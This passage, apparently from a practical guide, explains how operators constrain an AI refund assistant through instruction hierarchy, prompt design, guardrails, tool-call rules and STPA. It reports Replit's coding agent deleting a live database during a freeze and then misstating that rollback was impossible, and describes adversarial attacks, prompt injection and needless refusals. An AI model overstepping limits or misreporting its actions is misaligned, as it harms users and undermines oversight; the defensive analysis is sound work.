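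In training, each exercise gives the model a high-priority rule, such as including the word "kiwi", and a short program checks whether its answer obeys the rule. A second model writes lower-priority messages meant to make the model being trained break the rule, then tests and revises them. The model being trained earns a reward when it obeys. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so a model that refuses everything also misses rewards.

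This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. People who could keep refining their attacks made the original model break its rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%. That is a large improvement, but a shop still can't rely on an instruction to stop persistent customers.

The ranking also leaves some conflicts unresolved. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a small, fixed set of role labels, while an organisation may have many sources of instructions. The shop's refund policy, a seasonal campaign and a note from the manager could all be in the same system prompt with equal rank. Guo and colleagues used a checking prompt in which the later of two instructions with equal authority takes precedence. Under that rule, moving a paragraph to tidy the prompt could change the refund policy.

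McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, five times each. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. When text in a tool result conflicted with the user's task, they stuck to the task in 69.6%. The type of rule made a big difference:

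| Rule in the system prompt | Average compliance when the user pushes against it |
|---|---|
| Stay within permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Call a tool only with permitted values or targets | 91.5% |
| Do not use one named tool | 89.5% |
| Use no tools except those named | 70.4% |
| Use no tools at all | 53.2% |

The shop's $100 limit is most like the rule about permitted values. If the assistant followed the limit 91.5% of the time and 200 customers a month asked for more, it would overpay about 17 of them. GPT 5.4 followed this kind of rule in every test, while Qwen 3 235B followed it in 74.9% of tests.

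On matched tests, better wording raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. The added clauses included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. When the prompt also dictated the exact refusal, average compliance was only 85.0%, but an answer then had to both follow the rule and use that refusal to pass, so compliance with the original rule may not have fallen.

Mu and colleagues ran a similar test in early 2025 with 14 system prompts based on real ones. They wrote 239 user messages that either fitted the prompt or conflicted with it, and added 504 cases containing examples of unrelated tasks to distract the model. They concluded that even leading commercial models had plenty of room for improvement. In 2026, GPT-5-Mini passed 82% of the handwritten cases and 88% of the distractor cases, and OpenAI's ranking exercises raised these scores to 89% and 95%. So models have improved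 at this, and the remaining failures depend increasingly on which model the shop uses.

### What can be wrong with a prompt

A model that ranks instructions perfectly will still misbehave if the instructions are bad.

| Fault | Definition | Example in the shop's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No rule covers a case that occurs | Nothing explains what to do above $100 |
| Ambiguity | A rule has several reasonable readings | "$100" could apply to a refund, an order or a customer |
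| Conflict | No action satisfies two rules at once | "Satisfy every customer" and a firm limit |
| Too many rules | The model follows most rules but seldom all of them | Eighty rules on tone, layout, brand names and refunds |
| Stale rule | A rule has outlived its reason | The 60-day Christmas return period is still there in March |
| False statement | The prompt misdescribes the system | "These are test orders", on the live site |
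| Unreviewed edit | Somebody changes the prompt without a second person checking it | A developer raises the limit one evening to settle a complaint |

An omission can be hard to notice when the missing rule is written down somewhere else. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents in open-source projects that had written policies on AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. So if the shop's prompt refers to a policy document, the harness should put the relevant text into the model's input instead of relying on the model to look it up.

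The same study found that agents never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it over to a person. Quoting the ban word for word made one agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, refuse in 10% of cases and had no effect on the other three. The user had asked for the work, and a user's request usually ranks above a file in the project, so the agents weren't quite disobeying. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will refuse work or hand it over because a document requires it to.

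False statements in a system prompt can do harm even when the model follows every rule, as the cybersecurity tests showed when the model was wrongly told it had no internet access. Stale text includes old workarounds for weak models. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the rules after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After the ranking exercises, additions of this kind improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust.

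### How many rules a model can follow

Prompts tend to grow, because each complaint leads to a new rule and nobody removes the old ones. Errors add up across rules as they do across the steps of a workflow, so a model that follows each of 30 rules 99% of the time follows all 30 in only 74% of replies.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known test of this question. Twenty models wrote a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 given words, with five runs at each level. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions rather than wrong forms of a word, and with 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to include those near the top of the list.

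These scores are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun from May 2026, in which newer models included all 500 words. GPT 5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed, but acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

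Mixed rules are much harder to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Some rules set the essay's length, number of paragraphs and first and last words, and the others required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero with 80 rules. Writing the rules as bullet points, plain text, prose or tables made no consistent difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and did not clearly affect Sonnet 5.

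Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found an even lower limit with harder rules, such as avoiding a certain letter. She gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time and checked every answer with programs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, satisfied all the rules in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Failures were nearly independent, so no particular pair of rules caused them, and the order of the rules hardly mattered. Planning the answer first did not help. Letting the model correct itself or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two rules.

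The refund assistant has an easier task, because most of its rules apply only to certain requests and few of them concern spelling or length. But it still has to find the rule that applies. Mu and colleagues tested this with a game whose system prompt contained 1 to 20 if-then rules, with no conflicts or attacks. Pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The models they tested are old, and newer ones probably do much better, but an operator should measure this with its own prompt instead of relying on a keyword score.

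Putting fewer rules in each prompt is the remedy that works with any model. The shop can delete rules that no longer matter and give the refund path only the refund rules. It can also use code to enforce the rules that a program can check.

### Rewriting the refund prompt

Suppose the shop starts with this system prompt:

> You handle refunds for our shop. Satisfy every customer. Never exceed $100. Customers have 30 days.

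Each sentence sounds reasonable, but together they leave many ordinary requests undecided.

| Request | What the prompt leaves open | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| $130 for a kettle on day 12 | Whether to refuse, pay $100 or ask someone | Ask the manager |
| Two $80 kettles from one order | Whether the limit covers each refund or the whole order | It covers the order, so ask the manager |
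| $90 back, plus $40 of store credit as an apology | Whether credit counts | It counts, so ask the manager |
| $60 from an angry customer on day 31 | Whether keeping the customer happy justifies an exception | Refuse, and offer to pass the case to a person |
| A kettle bought 32 days ago and delivered 28 days ago | When the 30 days begin | On the day of purchase |
| A customer who wants a promise that the manager will agree | Whether the assistant may say so to please them | Make no promises |

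Ranking instructions by source doesn't help here, because "satisfy every customer" and "never exceed $100" come from the same source. Deccan AI, a vendor, reports that models nearly indistinguishable on clean instructions diverge sharply on contradictory ones.

Somebody at the shop has to make these decisions before anyone can write a better prompt. The result might be:

> Resolve refund requests under the rules below. Be polite and explain every refusal. Do not make an exception because a customer is disappointed.
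>
> 1. You may refund up to $100 per order in total, counting earlier refunds and store credit, if the customer asks within 30 days of purchase.
> 2. If the request is in time but the total would exceed $100, request the manager's approval for the full amount. Do not offer a smaller refund instead or predict the manager's answer.
> 3. After 30 days, decline and offer to pass the case to a person.
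> 4. Say that a refund has gone through only after the refund tool confirms it.
> 5. If these rules conflict or do not cover the case, use the "cannot complete" tool.

The new prompt replaces the impossible goal of satisfying everyone with a job the assistant can do. Rule 5 is for situations the shop didn't anticipate.

### Which clauses belong in code

A rule belongs in code if a program can check it against records the model does not control, and breaking it could cost significant money or have irreversible effects.

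| Clause | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite and explain refusals | Prompt | No program can define this well, and a lapse costs little |
| $100 per order | Code | The payment service can add up the refunds |
| 30 days from purchase | Code | The order database has the date |
| Manager's approval above $100 | Code | The payment service can require an approval record |
| Make no promises about the manager's answer | Prompt | It depends on the wording of the reply |
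| Confirm only completed refunds | Both | The harness can insert the real payment status, but the model writes the rest of the message |
| Pass on cases that the rules don't cover | Both | The model has to recognise the case, but the harness can also pass it on after repeated blocked calls |

The prompt should still mention the rules the code enforces. Otherwise the assistant may promise a customer $130, and the payment will then fail because it exceeds the limit. The harness can insert the limit into the prompt from the setting that the payment service uses, so the prompt stays correct when the shop changes it.

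### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 a coding agent ignored an instruction that nothing enforced. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing the agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

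The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still write to the production database. A freeze is also a blanket prohibition, the kind of rule that models followed least in McCauley and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose, because in those tests a user asked for the forbidden action, whereas here the user had forbidden it. Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it himself.

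The agent described its behaviour as panic. This explanation is weak evidence, as is the one from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

Separating the databases is the strongest of these fixes, as it would have been at PocketOS. The planning mode enforces the freeze if the harness withholds the tools that make changes. Stronger wording in the prompt might have made the deletion less likely, but Lemkin's instructions were already clear.

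### Do hard rules make assistants rigid?

One objection is that a good clerk sometimes bends the rules. If a loyal customer's broken kettle cost $104 with shipping, holding to a $100 refund limit would annoy the customer and save the shop only $4. A model that weighs the whole situation might handle this better than a program that compares two numbers.

But only a few rules need a program to enforce them. In the rewritten prompt, these are the limit, the date and the approval. The assistant still decides how to investigate a complaint, what to explain and when to bring in a person. The $104 refund is also still possible, because the limit only sends the request to the manager.

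Making the model itself stricter may make it more rigid than adding a check in code would. When Guo and colleagues left out the exercises that punish needless refusals, the model's score for avoiding such refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61. A check in code on the refund amount, by contrast, doesn't affect how the assistant answers a question about delivery times. Models that apply business rules themselves also sometimes block permitted actions as well as carry out forbidden ones, and Song and colleagues count both errors as rule violations.

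The objection holds for rules that depend on judgement. A program would be bad at deciding whether a complaint is sincere, so the shop should leave that decision to the model or a person and use the spending limit to contain their mistakes.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, a few lines in a prompt twice greatly changed the behaviour of Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In May it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change violated its policies and circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

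xAI restored the earlier prompt and announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. The Decoder notes that xAI had blamed an individual employee for a similar change in February. A review process that one person can skip twice in three months has the same weakness as Replit's code freeze.

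In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally added deprecated instructions. The instructions were live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI removed parts of them, compared the results and identified three lines, which Willison reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and the third to answer "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

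A chatbot that mirrors the tone of a hateful post is likely to produce another one, and nothing in the last two lines limits what it may say to be engaging, though both lines would look harmless to most reviewers. A shop that tells its assistant to match the customer's tone would have the same problem with abusive customers.

xAI's account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend. The new text told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The deliberate edit and the old lines point in the same direction, so both could have contributed. The tests were xAI's own, and an accident is a more comfortable explanation than a decision. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts,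 which would make the model part of the cause.

xAI said it had removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and would publish the new prompt. The measures from May had not prevented the July incident. On xAI's account, the harmful text arrived through code that assembles the prompt, so a review of the published prompt file alone would not have caught it.

### Managing changes to a prompt

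An organisation should treat a change to a prompt like a change to a program, because it can have the same effects. *Version control*, which programmers use for code, records every version of a file with its author, date and reason, and lets anyone responsible restore an earlier one. For a prompt, the record should also cover the tool descriptions, the settings and the code that combines them all.

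The Grok incident in July shows why the harness should also log the full text the model receives. The shop can then automatically compare it with the approved version and raise an alarm if an unexpected paragraph appears.

A second person should review and approve every change, and the publishing system should reject any version without that approval. In an emergency, the shop can let one person immediately restore an earlier approved version, but not write a new one. The reviewer should read the whole prompt, because a new sentence may conflict with an old one several pages away. Before release, the shop should rerun its behavioural tests, even if the change affects only the tone.

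The prompt also needs a named owner with the authority to decide what the policy means. In the shop this should be the person in charge of refunds, because a developer can correct the wording but shouldn't decide whether store credit counts towards the $100. The owner can keep a short note of each rule's purpose and, for temporary rules, an end date. The harness would then drop the Christmas return period on 1 February and notify the owner.

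## Guardrails

Even with a well-managed prompt, the model will sometimes request a refund that the shop's policy forbids. A guardrail can block, change or escalate that request before the refund is paid. How much a guardrail can guarantee depends on what it inspects and how it decides.

| What it inspects | Use in the shop | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Stops an abusive message before it reaches the model | Predict what the model will do with an ordinary message |
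| Output | Removes another customer's address from a reply | Reverse a payment that has already gone out |
| Tool call | Blocks a $900 refund for an $80 kettle | Catch a false promise in the reply |
| Accumulated state | Blocks the third small refund on one order | Work from incomplete records |

*Sapien* (2026) describes a language for writing rules that depend on an agent's earlier tool calls. A policy defines permitted sequences of calls, and the harness runs a new call only if adding it to the sequence so far could still produce a permitted one.

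A *fixed rule* is ordinary code, such as a check that a refund is no more than $100. It always gives the same result for the same input, so it can block every refund above $100, provided that every refund is checked and the amount and currency it reads are correct. But it can't determine whether a complaint is sincere.

A *trained classifier* scores each item and blocks those above a threshold the operator chooses. It can handle wording that no rule anticipates, but it offers no guarantee, and its measured error rates hold only for traffic like that in the test.

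One kind of guardrail is a *second model* that judges each item against written instructions, as in Claude Code's automatic review. The operator can change the policy without training a model, but models vary widely in how well they judge. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had 20 models judge conversations with AI companions, and their false-alarm rates on 465 safe conversations ranged from 3% to 90%.

These methods can also be combined, but the result is only as reliable as its weakest part. For example, a rule that blocks refunds "if the customer seems dishonest" depends on whatever judges honesty. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) therefore offers only two kinds of guarantee. One assumes that the rule's conditions are judged correctly, and the other bounds average risk under stated statistical assumptions.

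### Configuration faults

| Fault | Example in the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold comes from another use | A setting from a children's forum blocks angry but honest customers | Set it on the shop's own messages |
| A route or language has no check | The chat window has a filter, but the support inbox does not | List every route and send a test message through each |
| The filter receives text but not tool calls | The reply is polite and the refund is $900 | Check the tool call itself |
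| The output appears before the check finishes | The customer reads a promise that the filter then deletes | Hold each part of the reply until it passes |
| A timeout counts as a pass | The order database is slow, so the shop pays without checking the date | Queue the payment |
| A rule contradicts the prompt | The prompt requires a lookup to identify the customer, but the guardrail blocks all tools until that is done | Run ordinary tasks with the guardrail on |
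| Nobody reads the alerts | The guardrail blocks one customer forty times in a night | Give somebody the job, and alert on patterns |

Many gaps in coverage are documented defaults. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that Amazon's standard filters check the model's prompts and responses but not the parameters an agent passes to a tool, so the developer has to add that check. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the company's agent toolkit runs input checks only on the first agent in a workflow and output checks only on the last. If the shop's refund agent sits between a router and an agent that writes the reply, neither check runs on it. A separate tool check would cover the refund function, but not built-in tools such as the command line.

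How well a filter works can also depend on the language and format of the content. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, and warns that their quality may vary in others. Some filters accept only text, so they can't check images.

The last of these gaps can stay hidden because the model also refuses requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a system with a text-only filter refused nearly as many harmful image requests as one whose filter could process images. All of the first system's refusals came from the model. An operator who switched to a more compliant model would lose that protection without changing the filter. The shop should therefore count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals.

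OpenAI's input checks run alongside the agent by default to save time, so a tool may already have run by the time the input fails a check. OpenAI recommends making the agent wait when starting it early would be too costly or risky, as it would be for refunds.

When a check crashes or times out, the harness either lets the item through (the check *fails open*) or blocks it (it *fails closed*). Arcjet, a security vendor, documents that one of its checks fails open, so an "allow" result does not prove that the rules ran. That may be acceptable for a filter on tone, since an outage would otherwise stop the assistant from replying. A payment check should fail closed, and the shop can test whether it does by disconnecting the order database and requesting a refund.

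Reusing a classifier for a different purpose can be as bad as reusing its threshold. *Parallax* (2026) applied a classifier trained on injected text to an agent's actions, such as writing files and sending email. The classifier blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, with full confidence. When the system sent the types of action unsuited to the classifier to a different check, it blocked none of the 50.

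### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the filter blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the blocked requests (900 of 10,890) are harmful.

Reviewing the blocks at two minutes each takes 363 hours, and eleven out of twelve are false alarms, so people soon stop reading the alerts. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend prioritizing the review of cases in which a guardrail triggers, but that is realistic only if the number of alerts is manageable.

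The share of correct blocks depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 10% of requests were harmful, 91% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. Benchmarks usually contain a large share of harmful items, so their precision figures can be very misleading. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 91.8% precision for an input filter with a 9.5% miss rate and a 4.3% false-alarm rate. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, only about 2% of this filter's blocks would be correct.

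Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The table shows three hypothetical settings of one filter on the same million requests.

| Setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle | 10% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict | 3% | 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 2% |

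Moving the filter from the loose to the middle setting adds about 45 false alarms for each additional harmful request stopped. Moving it from middle to strict adds about 571. If a false alarm costs the shop $1 and a miss costs $100, the middle setting is the best of the three, but if a miss costs $10,000, the filter should be strict.

A stricter guardrail can stop more attacks but also block more harmless tasks. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested two blocking rules on one guard's saved predictions. The stricter rule cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.63% to 3.18%, but raised the share of harmless tasks blocked from 3.55% to 14.58%.

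A good threshold can also become unsuitable when the model is updated, even if nobody changes the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters that use a model's internal activations. They set each filter to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the filter. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and reached 15.12% in the worst. At that rate, a filter would block about 151,000 harmless requests out of the million above.

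The filters still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking would not have revealed the problem. The operator can fix it with little work by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold to flag 1% of them. Filters that work only from the text don't depend on the model in this way, but the shop should still recheck their thresholds when its customers or products change.

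### Adding a second layer

Suppose the shop adds a second filter that also misses 10% of harmful requests, and either filter can block a request. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same requests, the pair still misses 10%. The benefit of the second filter depends on the share of the first filter's misses that it catches. If it catches half, the pair misses 5%.

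False alarms also accumulate when either of two filters can block a request. Blocking only when both flag it greatly reduces false alarms but misses more requests that should be blocked.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped, of 1,000 | Harmless requests stopped, of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 900 | 9,990 |
| Either can block, errors independent | 990 | 19,880 |
| Either can block, errors identical | 900 | 9,990 |
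| Both must flag, errors independent | 810 | 100 |

Two text filters will both miss a harmful image, and a worker and a checker that rely on the same wrong record will make the same mistakes. A fixed limit on a refund tool backs up a text filter better than a second text filter does, because the limit doesn't depend on how a message is worded.

Anthropic uses the "both must flag" arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first classifier that screens all traffic and a second, which uses more compute, that rechecks whatever the first flags. The first can flag very readily, because a flag only triggers the second check. In one version, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Flagging this readily avoids most of the loss in the table's last row, where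 each filter misses 10%.

The final system combines a filter on the model's activations with a separate classifier in the second stage, partly because the two seem to pick up different signals. Cunningham and colleagues also found that judging a reply together with the request that led to it helps. In an earlier comparison, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt when one classifier judged both together as when separate classifiers judged each.

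### Over-blocking in recent comparisons

The final Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported 0.38% extra refusals for the first version, on 5,000 real conversations. These are some of the most useful figures on over-blocking because they come from ordinary users. The newer system's false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%, since that figure includes any correct flags. But the system screens for a narrow subject that rarely comes up, so a filter for rudeness or bad refund advice would probably have a higher false-alarm rate.

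Results for broader filters on benchmarks vary widely:

- *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some block large amounts of safe content. One of the more balanced models, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11% of safe ones. Disguised requests greatly reduced its accuracy.
- *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a 15.6% miss rate and a 26.8% false-alarm rate for its own filter. Of the 35 guards in its comparison, 25 had fewer false alarms and 8 had fewer misses. Through six rounds of added training data, better detection of disguised harmful requests repeatedly brought more blocking of disguised harmless ones.
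- *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of only 0.01% and 0.04% when its filter judged replies to harmless queries.

These figures are not directly comparable, because some benchmarks deliberately include harmless requests that look harmful. The choice of test data can affect the false-alarm rate more than the choice of filter. When judging replies, HiveTraceGuard-Pro had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on one test set and 56.3% on another. The shop therefore has to measure the rate on its own traffic, which it can do by running a new filter without letting it block anything and reading a sample of what it flags.

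A clearer description of the permitted job can reduce wrong approvals without the extra wrong blocks that a stricter threshold causes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested a guardrail on 2,000 messages, about half of which it should have blocked. Adding an allowlist cut wrong approvals from 249 to 99, while wrong blocks stayed at 37. Combining an allowlist with a blocklist cut wrong approvals to 20 but raised wrong blocks to 82.

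General-purpose filters also don't account for the operator's policy. On cases based on the EU AI Act, *Poly-Guard* (2025) gave Microsoft's Azure Content Safety an average score of 0.002 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 0.283, where 1 is perfect. The products may have improved since, but a filter for violence or hate won't detect that a refund is a day late.

### A rule at the tool call

The shop can enforce its refund limit with a rule that the harness applies to each request:

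```
rule refund_limit
when   the model requests a refund
allow  if the order belongs to the signed-in customer
       and the purchase was at most 30 days ago
       and this refund plus earlier refunds and credit
           on the order is at most 100.00 USD
hold   for the manager if only the last condition fails
block  in every other case, including missing data
```

Suppose a customer received $40 of credit on Monday and now wants $80 back for the kettle. When the model makes the call to refund $80, the harness pauses it and reads the owner, the date and the earlier credit from the shop's records, not from the conversation. The total would be $120, so the harness sends the request to the manager, however persuasive the customer was.

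The rule can still fail if the model sends two $80 refund requests for the same order at the same moment, because each check may find no earlier refund and allow the payment. The harness should therefore count a refund from the moment it sends the request, and keep counting it if the outcome is unknown.

The system in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) does this for actions that may happen only once. It also returns the reason for a block to the model, so in the shop the model could then ask for the manager's approval instead of retrying. In tests, blocked calls fell from 983 with a bare refusal to 719 when the reason was given, and agents later completed 48 actions properly, up from 34.

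### What rule systems prevent and what they cost

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the action to take, such as stopping or asking the user. One example rule requires confirmation before a money transfer to anyone outside the family. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid tool calls with particular arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each update would widen the agent's permissions. Updates that would do so need approval, and only 6% did.

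Later guardrails, from 2026, focus more on the operator's written policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses four hand-written rules for an airline's customer-service agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model to translate a policy document into rules, then automatically checks the rules for defects. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the guardrail's decisions match the formal rules.

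| System | Test | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Household robot tasks | Up to 79% in one hazard category, then 0% in all ten | 58.6%, then 54.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, with planted injections | 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline customer service | No comparable figure | 29.6%, then 42.0% |
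| Yu and colleagues | Airline customer service | 66.3% of calls that changed records, then 2.6% | Same or higher |
| Yu and colleagues | Retail customer service | 30.8% of such calls, then 6.9% | Same or higher |
| Sankar and colleagues | Airline, retail and telecom customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls, then none | 72.7%, then 70.9% |

Rules can help complete more tasks because a forbidden action often makes the task fail. In Reddy and colleagues' test, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the airline's records ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. The rules helped little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own conditions. If a shop's payment service enforces the refund limit, a guardrail with the same limit is mostly a backup.

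The zeros are less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result is little evidence of how the rules would handle hazards that nobody anticipated. Sankar and colleagues count only calls that their own formal rules forbid. With their guardrail in place, an AI judge that used the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without it. Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that nobody had turned into rules. The proof cannot detect such missing rules, nor can it detect a wrong record.

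Translating a policy into rules can introduce faults. One household rule that a model wrote for Wang and colleagues banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. In NOMOS, a draft rule blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in. Only 10 of NOMOS's 79 draft airline rules made it into the final set. Handwritten rules need checking too. Of Reddy and colleagues' four handwritten rules, one was right every time it blocked a call, but only 5% of another's blocks were correct.

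Yu and colleagues also ran Progent and their own system, NOMOS, on the same banking tasks. Without a guardrail, 46.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 79.2% of tasks when there was no attack. With Progent, these figures fell to 5.6% and 62.5%. With NOMOS, they fell to 0.0% and 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, the difference in task completion between the two systems could be due to chance.

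The gap in security may arise because Progent derives its rules from the user's request, and "pay the bill, like last month" doesn't name an account. NOMOS had a standing rule from the bank's policy that the agent may pay only accounts the user has named or paid before. That rule also blocked a legitimate bill from a new payee. CaMeL addresses the same problem by checking where each value came from, but this requires a different architecture.

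Some policies need rules that cover more than one agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks information as it passes between agents, so a rule can still apply after a hand-off. However, rules on tool calls can't prevent harm that lies entirely in the reply. In another of Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases with the guardrail, compared with 41.0% without it.

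That test also shows how much a badly fitting rule set can interfere with harmless tasks. The rules let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the agents completed as many as before.

Before a new rule goes live, the shop can check whether it would block legitimate work by replaying last month's correct refunds against it. Yu and colleagues ran this kind of check on old transcripts and found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs.

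## Finding faults by analysis and configuration checks

Replaying last month's refunds can reveal a rule that blocks too much, but not a missing rule. To find missing rules before the assistant runs, the shop can work backwards from the harm it wants to avoid.

### STPA on the refund assistant

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method of this kind, based on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Engineers use it mostly for aircraft, vehicles and other dangerous machines. It treats safety as a control problem. A person or program can cause an accident by giving a command in the wrong situation, even if every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps.

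1. **Define losses and hazards.** A *loss* is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as the shop losing money or a customer not getting money they are owed. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "a customer has received more for a purchase than the policy allows". "The model misreads the amount" is only a possible cause, and naming causes this early narrows the search.
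2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who commands what, and what information comes back. The manager approves or refuses large refunds and sees the request. The assistant orders payments and sees the order record and the payment status.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts look for situations in which it would create a hazard.
4. **Find the causes.** The analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a correct command might not take effect.

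A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command to pay a refund, the third step might produce this table:

| How the command is unsafe | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Given | The assistant refunds $80 while the customer's card company is already returning the same $80 after a dispute |
| Not given | A customer with a valid claim asks on day 12, and the assistant neither pays nor passes the case on |
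| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant pays before the manager has answered |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A batch of recall refunds stops after 17 of 40 customers |

The last row applies only to commands that continue over time, so a single refund has no entry there. The handbook describes the four types as provably complete, but analysts still have to identify the specific cases within each type, such as the card dispute. They should also list an unsafe command even when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

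In the card dispute, the cause is missing information. The order record shows a paid purchase with no refund, because disputes are in a separate system that the lookup tool doesn't read. A better model would make the same mistake. Reversing the unsafe command gives a constraint, that the assistant must not refund a purchase under dispute. The shop can turn this into a requirement:

> Before paying a refund, the payment service must check the purchase for a card dispute. If it finds one, or if the check fails, it must withhold the payment and send the case to a person.

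To test this, the shop creates three identical $80 purchases in staging. Only the first has an open dispute. A tester requests a refund for each directly from the payment service, disconnecting the dispute system before the third request. The service passes if its records show one refund, for the second purchase, and the other two cases are waiting for a person. The test doesn't involve the model, so it needs few repetitions. In a doctoral thesis, Abdulkhaleq developed algorithms that generate such tests from the results of an STPA.

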